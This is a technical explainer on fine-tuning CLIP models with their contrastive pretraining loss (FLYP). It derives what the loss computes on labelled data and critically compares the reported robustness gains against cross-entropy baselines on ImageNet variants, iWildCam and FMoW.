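# Fine-tuning contrastive image-text models with their own pretraining loss

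## How CLIP classifies images, and what ordinary fine-tuning does to it

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a machine-learning model that relates pictures to written descriptions. OpenAI introduced it in 2021, and other groups have since trained models of the same design on their own captioned images. CLIP can sort pictures into classes given only the class names. Fine-tuning, or further training on labelled examples, usually makes it much more accurate. The common recipe trains only the image half of the model, as an ordinary classifier with cross-entropy loss. Another recipe keeps both the image and text halves and continues training with the contrastive loss used in pretraining. Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) named this recipe FLYP in *Finetune like you pretrain* and reported that it outperforms the common one, both on pictures like the training data and on pictures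 that differ from it.

### Two encoders and a matching task

A CLIP model contains two neural networks. The image encoder *f* turns a picture into a vector of *d* numbers, and the text encoder *g* turns text into a vector of the same length. Because both vectors are in the same space, the cosine of the angle between them can score how well a text fits a picture. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the two networks together on 400 million image-text pairs, in batches of 32,768, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021).

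The training task is matching. Take a batch of *B* pictures *I*₁, …, *I*_B with their texts *T*₁, …, *T*_B, and write *s*ᵢⱼ for the cosine similarity between picture *i* and text *j*. The contrastive loss is

$$
\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2}\left[-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)} \;-\; \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(s_{ji}/\tau)}\right]
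$$

The left-hand sum measures how well the model matches each picture to its own text among the *B* texts in the batch, and the right-hand sum measures how well it matches each text to its own picture. The loss is small when matching pairs score well above mismatched ones, so training pulls the vectors of a true pair together and pushes the others apart. Each sum can be read as a classification problem with *B* possible answers, which change with every batch.

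The loss would hardly work without the temperature τ. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so with τ = 1 the largest and smallest exponentials could differ by a factor of at most *e*², about 7.4. In a batch of 32,768, the correct text could then never receive a probability above roughly 0.0002, however good the encoders were. CLIP learns τ along with its other parameters, starting from 0.07, and Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100. At that cap, a gap of 0.04 between two cosines becomes a gap of 4 in the exponent, or a factor of about 55 in probability. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) sums over the batch where the version above averages, and Goyal and colleagues leave out both the factor ½ and the temperature. Constant factors do not change the optimum, but the temperature matters, so anyone who implements the loss from Goyal and colleagues' formula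 has to put it back.

### Class names as a classifier

The matching task doesn't involve classes, but a class name can be turned into a caption. For each of *K* classes, the text encoder converts a class-name prompt such as "a photo of a heron" into a vector, which is then scaled to length one. These *K* vectors, *w*₁ to *w*_K, form the zero-shot head. A head is the final layer of a classifier, which turns an image vector into one score per class, and "zero-shot" means that it is built without labelled examples of the task. The score of class *k* for a picture *I* is the cosine between *w*_k and the image vector, divided by τ, and the model predicts the class with the highest score.

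Suppose we use CLIP to tell herons, cranes and pelicans apart in a wildlife survey, and a photograph has cosine similarities of 0.31, 0.27 and 0.22 with the three prompts. Dividing by τ = 0.01 gives scores of 31, 27 and 22, which a softmax converts to probabilities of about 98% for heron, just under 2% for crane and almost nothing for pelican. To add storks, we write a fourth prompt.

The wording of the prompt affects the result. A bare class name gives the text encoder no context to tell whether "crane" means a bird or a machine, or whether "boxer" means a dog or an athlete. Radford and colleagues therefore put class names into sentence templates. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, they averaged over 80 templates to produce each class vector.

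### Adding a trained head

The zero-shot head is a matrix with one vector per class, which is also what the last layer of any ordinary classifier looks like. Standard fine-tuning builds on this. It takes the image encoder, places a head *W* on top, and minimises the cross-entropy

$$
\ell(I, y) = -\log\frac{\exp(z_y)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(z_k)}, \qquad z = W\,\bar f(I)
$$

where *y* is the correct label, *z* holds the *K* class scores and the bar marks an image vector of length one. In cross-entropy fine-tuning, gradient descent changes both the head and the image encoder. The text encoder takes no part, except that it may have supplied the starting head. In linear probing the encoder stays frozen and only the head learns. This is much cheaper, since the encoder has to process each training picture only once.

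Fine-tuning with the same loss can start from different values of *W*. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, describe a randomly initialised head as the standard practice, but such a head contains no information about the classes when the encoder begins to change. For CLIP, *W* can instead start as the text embeddings of the class-name prompts, so that training begins at the model's zero-shot accuracy. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) do this in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, as do Goyal and colleagues in their cross-entropy baseline. *W* can also start as a head already fitted to the task by linear probing, a two-stage procedure that Kumar and colleagues named LP-FT. In a paper, "fine-tuning" without further detail may refer to any of these, and the choice affects the results considerably.

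### Familiar and shifted test data

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on new pictures from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on pictures of the same classes from a different source. Wortsman and colleagues instead use the terms "reference" and "shifted" data, because a zero-shot model has never trained on the "in" distribution. Their objection is fair, but ID and OOD are still the usual terms.

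Five test sets serve as the shifted versions of ImageNet:

- ImageNet-V2 repeats the collection of the original test set and differs from it only mildly.
- ImageNet-R contains renditions, such as paintings and sculptures, of 200 ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-A contains natural photographs from 200 classes that a ResNet-50, an older standard network, misclassified.
- ImageNet-Sketch replaces photographs with sketches.
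- ObjectNet shows objects in varied scenes and shares 113 classes with ImageNet.

Papers usually report the mean accuracy over the five, or over four when they leave out ObjectNet.

Two further datasets come from WILDS, a benchmark of shifts that arise in real use. One of them, iWildCam, has 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, and the task is to name which of 182 animal species each shows (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020, *WILDS*). The training pictures come from 243 cameras and the OOD test pictures from 48 others (*Improving Baselines in the Wild*, 2021). Each camera photographs the same background and resident animals day after day, so a model can learn to recognize the site instead of the animals, which doesn't help at a new site. The score is macro F1. For each species, it takes the harmonic mean of precision (the share of pictures given that label that show the species) and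 recall (the share of the species' pictures that the model finds). It then averages over species, so rare animals count as much as common ones. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) notes that many species have ten or fewer test pictures, too few for a good estimate, and that some labels are wrong because they derive from annotations of whole video events. Differences of a point or so on iWildCam are therefore weak evidence.

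In FMoW (Functional Map of the World), models classify the type of building or land use in a satellite image into one of 62 categories, such as "hospital" or "impoverished settlement". *Contextual Vision Transformers for Robust Representation Learning* (2023) describes a version with 141,696 images, in which the training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the OOD test images from 2016 to 2018. The score is worst-region accuracy, a model's accuracy in the region of the world where it does worst. Kumar and colleagues instead trained on images from North America and tested on images from Africa and Europe, so their FMoW results are not directly comparable with the others.

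### What cross-entropy fine-tuning gains and loses

Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16, a mid-sized CLIP model whose image encoder is a transformer that reads the picture in patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Cross-entropy fine-tuning on ImageNet, starting from the zero-shot head, raised its ImageNet accuracy from 68.3% to 81.4%. But its average accuracy on the five shifted test sets, which test recognition of the same objects outside ImageNet, fell from 58.7% to 54.8%.

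The average does not show how much the change in accuracy varied between test sets. In Goyal and colleagues' breakdown, accuracy rose by about 9 points on ImageNet-V2, as expected for a test set that closely matches the training distribution. It fell by almost 12 points on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions, and by 12 on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs chosen for their difficulty. The losses on ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet were about 2 points each.

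Linear probing gains less on ImageNet and loses less on the shifts, reaching 79.9% and 57.2% in the same study. End-to-end fine-tuning has a similar effect on larger models. For ViT-L/14@336px, a bigger CLIP model that takes in higher-resolution pictures, Wortsman and colleagues found that it raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 86.2% but lowered the shifted average from 73.4% to 68.6%. Crabbé and colleagues compared zero-shot and fine-tuned versions across five encoder architectures and several pretraining collections. Fine-tuning on ImageNet reduced robustness, though in almost all cases some of it remained. They measured robustness partly as "effective robustness", the accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model trained only on ImageNet would reach at the same ImageNet accuracy. By that measure, a model can lose robustness even while its OOD accuracy rises. The fall from 58.7% to 54.8%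 is worse because OOD accuracy itself dropped.

Crabbé and colleagues also report that CLIP models trained contrastively on captioned ImageNet pictures alone showed no effective robustness. Like Fang and colleagues before them, they attribute CLIP's robustness to the quality and diversity of its pretraining data. If they are right, the contrastive loss does not create robustness on its own, and any advantage it has in fine-tuning would have to come from preserving what the model learned from that data.

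On the WILDS datasets, where CLIP's zero-shot scores are poor, fine-tuning improves OOD performance. In Goyal and colleagues' runs, cross-entropy fine-tuning raised OOD macro F1 on iWildCam from 11.0 to 35.0 and worst-region accuracy on FMoW from 18.7% to 39.2%. ID scores rose even more, to 48.1 and 68.5%, leaving a large gap between ID and OOD performance. The concern that fine-tuning damages CLIP applies to datasets where the zero-shot model was already good.

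More recently, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, compared the encoder's image vectors before and after fine-tuning. They used centered kernel alignment, an index that equals 1 when two sets of vectors differ at most by rotation and overall scale, and found a value of 0.40. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a vector down into a short list of recognisable features, and found an overlap of only 0.19 between the features active before and after. The low overlap probably overstates the loss, because they had fitted the autoencoder to the original model and it could assign different features to vectors that had merely rotated. Rotation does not affect the alignment index, and a value of 0.40 indicates a large change.

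The loss of accuracy from this change is less certain than the headline pair suggests. The ImageNet variants are still a standard test bed in 2026. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026), for example, fine-tunes CLIP ViT-B/16 and tests it on all five. Several papers report a cross-entropy baseline for the same model, and the table compares four of these baselines with the zero-shot model, using mean accuracy on the four test sets they all share. One baseline comes from *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning against adversarial images. Morelli and colleagues took theirs from a 2025 paper by Kim and colleagues.

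| Cross-entropy baseline, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | V2 | R | A | Sketch | Mean of the four shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot model, no fine-tuning | 68.3 | 61.9 | 77.7 | 50.0 | 48.3 | 59.5 |
| Kumar and colleagues | 81.7 | 71.5 | 52.4 | 27.8 | 40.5 | 48.1 |
| *The Geometry of Robustness* | 81.3 | 70.6 | 65.6 | 36.6 | 45.1 | 54.5 |
| Goyal and colleagues | 81.3 | 71.2 | 66.1 | 37.8 | 46.1 | 55.3 |
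| Morelli and colleagues | 81.3 | 71.7 | 71.3 | 44.5 | 49.1 | 59.1 |

The four baselines are within half a point of one another on ImageNet, but fine-tuning lowers accuracy on the shifted sets by anywhere from 0.4 to more than 11 points. Kumar and colleagues' randomly initialized head is one likely reason for their low figures. Their runs also used a smaller batch than those of Goyal and colleagues (128 images against 512) and a different search over training settings, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the head.

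Training settings alone can produce differences of this size. Wortsman and colleagues trained the same model for ten epochs (passes through the data) at two learning rates, 3·10⁻⁵ and 3·10⁻⁶. ImageNet accuracy differed by 0.3 points and accuracy under shift by up to 8. Tuning only on ImageNet, as Goyal and colleagues did to keep the shifted sets for evaluation, therefore gives almost no signal about which run is more robust. Wortsman and colleagues addressed this with weight interpolation, which averages the weights of the fine-tuned and zero-shot models. Because of this spread, a gain of a few OOD points for FLYP over "standard fine-tuning" depends heavily on the settings used for that baseline.

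## The contrastive fine-tuning procedure and what its loss computes

FLYP has no separately trained head. Goyal and colleagues turn each label into a caption, and the text encoder supplies the class vectors throughout training. The procedure is simple, but it is less obvious what the loss computes on labelled data, because the pretraining loss treats each image in a batch as having its own caption, and many images in a labelled batch have the same caption.

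### One training step

A single step of FLYP runs as follows:

1. Sample a batch of *B* labelled pictures.
2. For each picture, draw one class-name prompt at random from the templates for its label, such as "a photo of a small heron" for a picture labelled "heron".
3. Pass the pictures through the image encoder and the prompts through the text encoder, scale all the vectors to length one, and compute the contrastive loss on the *B* pairs.
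4. Update the weights of both encoders by gradient descent.

After training, classification works as it does for the zero-shot model, except that the class vectors come from the fine-tuned text encoder. The templates are the same as in CLIP's zero-shot classifiers, with 80 for ImageNet but only one for some smaller datasets.

The temperature τ also changes during training. In *StarFT*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) include τ in the FLYP loss and describe fine-tuning as updating it together with both encoders. They also contrast FLYP with cross-entropy fine-tuning, which discards the class names and leaves a classifier for a fixed list of classes. A FLYP model still accepts any text, although Kim and colleagues doubt that it handles prompts unlike those in the fine-tuning set as well as the original CLIP does.

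### Settings and model selection

Goyal and colleagues trained with AdamW, a standard variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, and lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve. They used batches of 512 images for ImageNet and 256 for every other dataset. Outside ImageNet, they tried five learning rates, from 10⁻² down to 10⁻⁶, with five strengths of weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. ImageNet runs took more compute, so they tried three learning rates and two weight decays there.

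They used only accuracy on in-distribution validation data to choose among these runs and decide when to stop each one. If a dataset had no public validation split, they set aside a fifth of the training images. For few-shot tasks with only 4, 16 or 32 examples, they drew an equally small validation set, repeated the whole draw 50 times and kept the settings with the lowest average validation loss.

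The comparison is fair in one respect, because cross-entropy fine-tuning went through the same search. But neighbouring learning rates in the search differ by a factor of ten, and a change of that size moved accuracy under distribution shift by up to 8 points in Wortsman and colleagues' runs. The best rate for one loss could easily lie between two of the tested rates while the best rate for the other is one of them.

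### Earlier uses of the idea

Goyal and colleagues claim as new only their finding that the procedure outperforms more elaborate methods. They credit *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (Pham, Dai and colleagues, 2021) with a similar approach. Pham and colleagues built BASIC, a family of CLIP-like models at Google with up to 3 billion weights. They then continued contrastive training of the finished models on 1%, 10%, 20% and 50% of ImageNet's labelled pictures, with the class names as texts. They kept the contrastive loss because a new linear classifier might behave differently from the zero-shot one and confound the comparison.

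The models became more accurate on ImageNet as they trained on more labels. Their accuracy stayed level or rose slightly on ImageNet-V2 but dropped significantly on the other four shifted test sets. In the worst case, a gain of 3 points on ImageNet came with a loss of 8.3 points on ImageNet-R. Pham and colleagues did not run a cross-entropy version, so we can't tell from their experiment whether cross-entropy would have lost more. The results do show that fine-tuning with the pretraining loss, as in FLYP, can reduce robustness.

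BASIC also used class names as captions in pretraining, before anyone described the practice as a way of fine-tuning. Part of its pretraining data came from JFT, a Google collection of 5 billion labelled images, and Pham and colleagues made a text for each image by joining its class names with "and".

### How FLYP departs from pretraining

Fine-tuning uses the same loss formula as pretraining, but under different conditions, and the texts change most. A web caption describes a particular picture, whereas a class-name prompt names only the picture's category. ImageNet fine-tuning with 80 templates and 1,000 classes has 80,000 possible texts, while a two-class task with one template has two.

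Fine-tuning also uses smaller batches, with 512 or 256 pairs instead of the 32,768 in CLIP's pretraining. Batches this small would significantly hurt the model in pretraining. Pham and colleagues trained their medium-sized model on equal numbers of examples with different batch sizes, and zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose from 64.8% with batches of 4,096 to 70.1% with batches of 32,768. They also proved a bound on the gap between training and test loss that shrinks as the batch grows. The texts in a batch are a sample of all the texts that a picture might be compared with, and a small sample represents them poorly.

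A labelled task has far fewer texts to sample than pretraining, so batch size should matter less, and the results mostly support this. When Goyal and colleagues halved the batch, ID accuracy on ImageNet and both scores on iWildCam barely changed. OOD accuracy fell by about 1 point on ImageNet and 0.5 points on FMoW. The FMoW drop is smaller than the width of the confidence interval for FLYP's score on that dataset.

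FLYP also starts without the running averages of past gradients from pretraining, which AdamW uses to scale its steps, and it uses a new learning-rate schedule. So "finetune like you pretrain" describes the loss and the pair of encoders, but describes the rest of the training process only loosely.

### The image-to-text half on labelled data

In the contrastive loss formula, the left-hand sum is the image-to-text half and the right-hand sum is the text-to-image half. Goyal and colleagues do not give the derivation below, which is worked out here from that formula. It assumes one prompt per class, which should make little difference, since they found the same ImageNet accuracy with one template as with 80.

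Let *z*ᵢ_c be the score of class *c* for picture *i*, again the cosine divided by τ. Let *n*_c be the number of pictures of class *c* in the batch, and let *y* be the correct class of picture *i*. The batch then contains *n*_c identical copies of the prompt for class *c*, and the denominator of the loss can collect them:

$$
-\log\frac{\exp(z_{iy})}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(z_{iy_j})}
= -\log\frac{\exp(z_{iy})}{\sum_{c} n_c\exp(z_{ic})}
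= -\log\frac{\exp(z_{iy}+\log n_y)}{\sum_{c}\exp(z_{ic}+\log n_c)} + \log n_y
$$

The sums over *c* run over the classes present in the batch. The fraction on the right is the softmax of ordinary cross-entropy, with log *n*_c added to the score of each class. The last term, log *n*_y, depends only on which pictures are in the batch, so it has no gradient and changes only the reported value of the loss.

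Suppose a picture of a cat scores 25 for cat, 24 for dog and 20 for truck. If the batch holds one cat, one dog and one truck, the image-to-text term for this picture equals the cross-entropy. The table compares this batch with one that adds a second cat and another that adds a second dog. The last column gives the size of the gradient on the dog score, which measures how hard one step pushes the picture away from "dog".

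| Pictures in the batch | Image-to-text term | Constant part, log *n*_cat | Part that training can change | Push away from "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cat, 1 dog, 1 truck (plain cross-entropy) | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 | 0.268 |
| 2 cats, 1 dog, 1 truck | 0.865 | 0.693 | 0.172 | 0.155 |
| 1 cat, 2 dogs, 1 truck | 0.555 | 0 | 0.555 | 0.422 |

The second cat raises the term from 0.318 to 0.865, but 0.693 of that total is the constant log 2. The remaining 0.172, which training can change, is smaller than under plain cross-entropy. The formula does count the second copy of "a photo of a cat" as a wrong answer, but this only weakens the gradient's pull towards "cat" and can never reverse it. A second dog strengthens the push away from "dog".

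In a batch of 256 pictures split evenly between two classes, the constant is log 128, or 4.85, for every picture. A model that scores both classes equally has an image-to-text loss of log 256, or 5.55, and a perfect model has a loss of 4.85. The training loss therefore looks almost flat while the classifier goes from guessing to perfect. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2025), in *A Mathematical Perspective On Contrastive Learning*, find a similar constant in the general contrastive loss. Replacing the sums in its denominators with averages over *N* samples lowers the loss by log *N* and leaves the best encoders unchanged.

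With several templates per class, the identity is only approximate, because texts of the same class no longer have identical vectors. The template is drawn at random, so an image doesn't indicate whether its text will contain "a photo of" or "a painting of". Training can reduce the part of the loss due to the choice of template only by making a class's templates score similarly.

Cross-entropy fine-tuning compares every picture with all *K* classes at every step, while a FLYP step leaves out the text vectors of classes absent from the batch. If ImageNet's 1,000 classes were equally common, a batch of 512 would contain about 400 of them on average, and a batch of 256 about 225, so each step would leave out most classes. That may be why halving the batch lowered OOD accuracy somewhat on ImageNet but not on iWildCam, though Goyal and colleagues did not test this explanation.

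### The offset as a correction for unbalanced classes

The added log *n*_c resembles a correction used for long-tailed data, in which a few classes supply most of the examples. A classifier trained with cross-entropy on such data favours the common classes. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, correct this by adding the logarithm of each class's frequency to its score during training and leaving it out at prediction. Using counts instead of frequencies adds the same constant to every score, which a softmax ignores. The image-to-text half of FLYP is therefore their loss at its standard setting, with class counts from the current batch in place of frequencies from the whole training set.

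*Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2020) proposed the Balanced Softmax loss for the same problem. As given in *Class Instance Balanced Learning for Long-Tailed Classification* (2023), the Balanced Softmax formula multiplies each class term by *n*_c, as in the collected denominator above, but uses counts from the whole training set.

Suppose a wildlife survey has nine heron photographs for every crane photograph, and one blurred picture fits both species equally well. The picture is then nine times as likely to show a heron. A model trained with cross-entropy learns to score heron higher by log 9, or about 2.2, and predicts heron. When the model is trained with the offset, the formula already includes the log 9, so the model learns equal scores for the two species. If the offset is left out at prediction, the two species tie, and any slight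 sign of a crane leads the model to predict crane.

Menon and colleagues show that this minimises the balanced error, which averages the error rates of the classes so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. FLYP also predicts without the offset, because it picks the class with the highest cosine. The effect on a benchmark should therefore depend on its metric. iWildCam's macro F1 weights all species equally, which favours this kind of correction, although F1 differs from balanced error. The correction can lower plain accuracy when the test data have the same imbalance as the training data.

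This suggests that FLYP may do well on iWildCam for a reason unrelated to matching the pretraining process. A control that takes little compute could test this conjecture. Menon and colleagues describe a second version of their method that trains with ordinary cross-entropy and then subtracts the log class frequencies from the scores. Applying that subtraction to a cross-entropy baseline would separate the benefit of class balancing from any other benefit of the contrastive loss. The two versions may produce different networks, since Menon and colleagues expect them to be equivalent only for convex problems.

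### The text-to-image half

The text-to-image half has no counterpart in cross-entropy. For the pictures of class *c* it contributes, before averaging over the batch,

$$
-\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\log\frac{\exp(z_{ic})}{\sum_{m=1}^{B}\exp(z_{mc})}
$$

In the text-to-image half of the FLYP loss, the denominator runs over all the pictures in the batch for a single class, whereas cross-entropy compares classes for a single picture. The FLYP gradient on a heron photograph therefore depends on all the other photographs in the batch, while the cross-entropy gradient with fixed text vectors does not.

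Suppose a batch contains two cat pictures that score 25 and 23 for "a photo of a cat", that every other picture in the batch scores far lower for that text, and that both cats score far lower for every other class. Cross-entropy is then close to zero for both, so training on it would barely change their scores. In the text-to-image half of the contrastive loss, the two pictures get probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 for the cat text, and their average loss is 1.13. The lowest possible average is log 2, or 0.69, reached when their scores are equal. A gradient step therefore raises the score of the weaker cat picture and lowers that of the stronger one. The text-to-image half evens out scores within a class as well as separating the class from other pictures.

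The two halves of the loss constrain different things. Adding a constant to all of one picture's class scores leaves cross-entropy unchanged but changes the text-to-image half, because it shifts that picture's score relative to the others for every text. Adding a constant to one class's score for every picture changes cross-entropy but not the text-to-image half.

Baptista and colleagues describe one half of the loss as fitting the distribution of texts given an image, and the other as fitting the distribution of images given a text. They treat classifier fine-tuning as minimizing a one-sided loss that fits only the distribution of labels given an image. They freeze the image encoder and train one vector and one offset per class. The offset appears where log *n*_c does in FLYP, but it is learned from the data, whereas the batch determines log *n*_c. On this account, classification does not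 need the text-to-image half, because a classifier never has to pick an image for a given label.

Their mathematical results give this view some support. For normally distributed data and linear encoders, a one-sided loss can recover both the mean and the covariance of the distribution it targets if the shared vector space has enough dimensions. The standard two-sided loss recovers the two conditional means but not the covariances. These results assume unlimited data and very simple encoders, so they are weak evidence about fine-tuning a large transformer, where a term that is useless for the final task could still act as a helpful constraint during training.

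The best possible scores under each loss are also worth comparing. With unlimited data and fully flexible encoders, cross-entropy is lowest when *z*ᵢ_c equals the log probability of class *c* given the picture, up to an amount that may vary from picture to picture. The contrastive loss is lowest when *z*ᵢ_c equals, up to one overall constant,

$$
\log\frac{P(\text{class } c \mid \text{picture } i)}{P(\text{class } c)}
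$$

which measures how much more probable the class becomes once the picture is known. For any one picture, the two sets of ideal scores rank the classes identically if all classes are equally common. If they are not, the contrastive scores favour rare classes, as in the heron example. So on a balanced dataset the losses have no disagreement about the ideal classifier. Any advantage for FLYP there must come from the route that training takes with limited data, or from how the model behaves on pictures unlike those it trained on.

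### Why masking class collisions changes the loss

When a batch has many cat pictures, the denominator for each one includes the texts of all the others, which count as wrong even though they also read "a photo of a cat". An obvious response to these class collisions is to mask the duplicate texts by deleting their terms from the denominator. Goyal and colleagues tried this on a two-class task and found that it slightly lowered accuracy. They took this as a sign that fine-tuning should match pretraining exactly, but the formula for the loss may offer a more mundane explanation.

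Masking deletes the extra copies of the correct text but keeps every copy of the wrong ones. The image-to-text term for a picture of class *y* becomes

$$
-\log\frac{\exp(z_{iy})}{\exp(z_{iy})+\sum_{c\neq y} n_c\exp(z_{ic})}
$$

Suppose a batch has 128 pictures from each of two classes, and one picture scores 2 points higher for its own class than for the other. Without masking, the 128 copies of each class's text cancel, and the probability of the right class is 1/(1 + *e*⁻²), or 0.88, the same as in plain cross-entropy. Masking leaves one copy of the correct text and 128 copies of the wrong one, so the probability falls to 1/(1 + 128*e*⁻²), or 0.055.

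The gradient on the picture's scores is 0.12 without masking and 0.95 with it, about eight times as large. To get back to a probability of 0.88, the picture would need a gap of 6.85, the original 2 plus log 128. At a temperature of 0.01, the two cosines would have to differ by 0.069 instead of 0.02. Masking therefore acts like a large margin, an extra amount by which the right class's score must exceed the other's before the loss becomes small. The margin depends on the batch, and a larger batch with the same two classes would increase it.

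A large margin can be harmful when labels are uncertain. Suppose images of a certain kind belong to one of two classes 88% of the time and to the other 12%. The unmasked image-to-text loss is lowest when the score gap for these images is 2, which gives the correct probability of 88%. The masked loss is lowest at a gap of about 6.7, which an ordinary softmax would convert to 99.9%.

Masking also undoes most of the correction for unbalanced classes. In a batch of 230 herons and 26 cranes, the best classifier under the unmasked image-to-text loss predicts crane as soon as the picture is more typical of cranes than of herons. Under plain cross-entropy, the picture must be 8.8 times as typical of cranes, which is the ratio of the two counts. Under the masked loss, it must be 8.6 times as typical. This fits with Menon and colleagues' finding that a margin based only on the frequency of the wrong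 class does not minimise the balanced error.

One repair is to count every copy of the right text as correct inside the logarithm, as some multi-positive losses do. This only removes the constant log *n*_y from the image-to-text term, so it does not change that term's gradient. Another is to include each class once in the denominator, which gives plain cross-entropy over the classes in the batch. The masked version does neither, so its lower accuracy is weak evidence that fine-tuning has to reproduce the pretraining loss exactly.

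## Reported gains under ImageNet variants, WILDS shifts and few-shot training

On a balanced dataset, the contrastive loss and cross-entropy have the same ideal classifier, so the case for FLYP depends on how each loss performs in practice. Goyal and colleagues compared FLYP with linear probing (LP), cross-entropy fine-tuning (FT), LP-FT and L2-SP, which adds to FT a penalty for moving the weights away from their pretrained values. They tested the methods on ImageNet, iWildCam and FMoW using OpenAI's ViT-B/16 model, trained each one five times and report 95% confidence intervals.

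### Results on the three benchmarks

The table gives the scores of the fine-tuned models without weight interpolation. The number after ± is half the width of the interval, which on ImageNet is never more than 0.1.

| Test data | Zero-shot | LP | FT | L2-SP | LP-FT | FLYP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ID | 68.3 | 79.9 | 81.4 | 81.6 | 81.8 | 82.6 |
| ImageNet OOD | 58.7 | 57.2 | 54.8 | 57.9 | 60.5 | 60.2 |
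| iWildCam ID | 8.7 | 44.5 ± 0.6 | 48.1 ± 0.5 | 48.6 ± 0.4 | 49.7 ± 0.5 | 52.2 ± 0.6 |
| iWildCam OOD | 11.0 | 31.1 ± 0.4 | 35.0 ± 0.5 | 35.3 ± 0.3 | 34.7 ± 0.4 | 35.6 ± 1.2 |
| FMoW ID | 20.4 | 48.2 ± 0.1 | 68.5 ± 0.1 | 68.6 ± 0.1 | 68.4 ± 0.2 | 68.6 ± 0.2 |
| FMoW OOD | 18.7 | 30.5 ± 0.3 | 39.2 ± 0.7 | 39.4 ± 0.6 | 40.4 ± 1.0 | 41.3 ± 0.8 |

FLYP scores higher than FT in all six rows, but the size of the gain varies a lot. It is 1.2 points ID and 5.4 points OOD on ImageNet, 4.1 points ID and 0.6 points OOD on iWildCam, and 0.1 points ID and 2.1 points OOD on FMoW.

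The OOD gain on iWildCam is 0.6 ± 1.3 if the errors of the two methods are independent, so it could easily be zero. The FMoW gain of 2.1 ± 1.1 is probably not zero. These intervals describe how much repeated runs differ, and presumably leave out the uncertainty about which learning rate and weight decay the search selected.

The comparison with LP-FT tells us more about the effect of the loss, because LP-FT trains with cross-entropy throughout. LP-FT beats FT by 5.7 points on the shifted ImageNet sets, slightly more than FLYP does, so a large OOD gain over FT is possible without the contrastive loss. Under shift on iWildCam and FMoW, FLYP is 0.9 points ahead of LP-FT, with an uncertainty of about 1.3 points in both cases. FLYP's clear advantages over LP-FT are in ID accuracy, where it leads by 0.8 points on ImageNet and 2.5 on iWildCam.

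Goyal and colleagues count FLYP as the best method in 9 of 10 comparisons, four of which use interpolation. Of the other six, shown in the table, FLYP beats every baseline in four, ties with L2-SP on FMoW ID and trails LP-FT on ImageNet OOD. Goyal and colleagues also repeated the ImageNet experiment with a ViT-B/16 pretrained on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, and FLYP finished slightly ahead of LP-FT under distribution shift. The order of the two methods depends on the pretrained model, so their ImageNet OOD results are best read as a tie.

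### ImageNet variant by variant

The average over the five shifted test sets hides large differences between them. A few entries in this breakdown differ from those in the previous table by 0.1 or 0.2 points.

| Test set | Zero-shot | LP | FT | LP-FT | FLYP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3 | 79.9 | 81.3 | 81.7 | 82.6 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.9 | 69.8 | 71.2 | 72.1 | 73.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.7 | 70.8 | 66.1 | 73.5 | 71.4 |
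| ImageNet-A | 50.0 | 46.4 | 37.8 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.3 | 46.9 | 46.1 | 50.3 | 49.6 |
| ObjectNet | 55.4 | 52.1 | 53.3 | 58.2 | 58.7 |
| Mean of the five shifts | 58.7 | 57.2 | 54.9 | 60.3 | 60.2 |

FLYP's largest gain over FT is 10.3 points on ImageNet-A, where FT lost the most accuracy. FLYP recovers about five sixths of that loss, but less than half of FT's loss on ImageNet-R. It scores 71.4% on ImageNet-R, compared with 77.7% for the zero-shot model, so zero-shot CLIP is better at classifying paintings and cartoons of ImageNet objects than CLIP fine-tuned on photographs with either loss. Pham and colleagues' much larger models also lost the most accuracy on ImageNet-R.

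FLYP's mean over the five sets is 1.5 points above the zero-shot model's, but only because it gains 11.1 points on ImageNet-V2, the mildest shift. Over the other four sets, FLYP averages 0.9 points below the zero-shot model, and LP-FT about half a point below. So on shifts that substantially change how the images look, both methods roughly preserve CLIP's robustness but don't improve it.

LP-FT is 2.1 points better than FLYP on ImageNet-R and 0.7 better on ImageNet-Sketch, the two test sets without ordinary photographs. FLYP is 0.5 to 0.9 points better on the three sets of photographs. These differences are small, and with only one pair of methods to compare, they could be due to the choice of settings.

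### The headline averages

Goyal and colleagues summarise the results as an average OOD gain of 4.2 points over standard fine-tuning, across seven OOD datasets. Those seven are the five ImageNet variants plus iWildCam and FMoW. The sum behind the average is

$$
\frac{5 \times 5.4 + 0.6 + 2.1}{7} = \frac{29.7}{7} \approx 4.2
$$

and ImageNet supplies 27 of the 29.7 points. The five variants all test the same fine-tuned model, so they aren't five independent trials of the method. If each of the three training tasks has equal weight, the average gain is 2.7 points. For iWildCam and FMoW alone, the two shifts that arise in real use, it is about 1.4.

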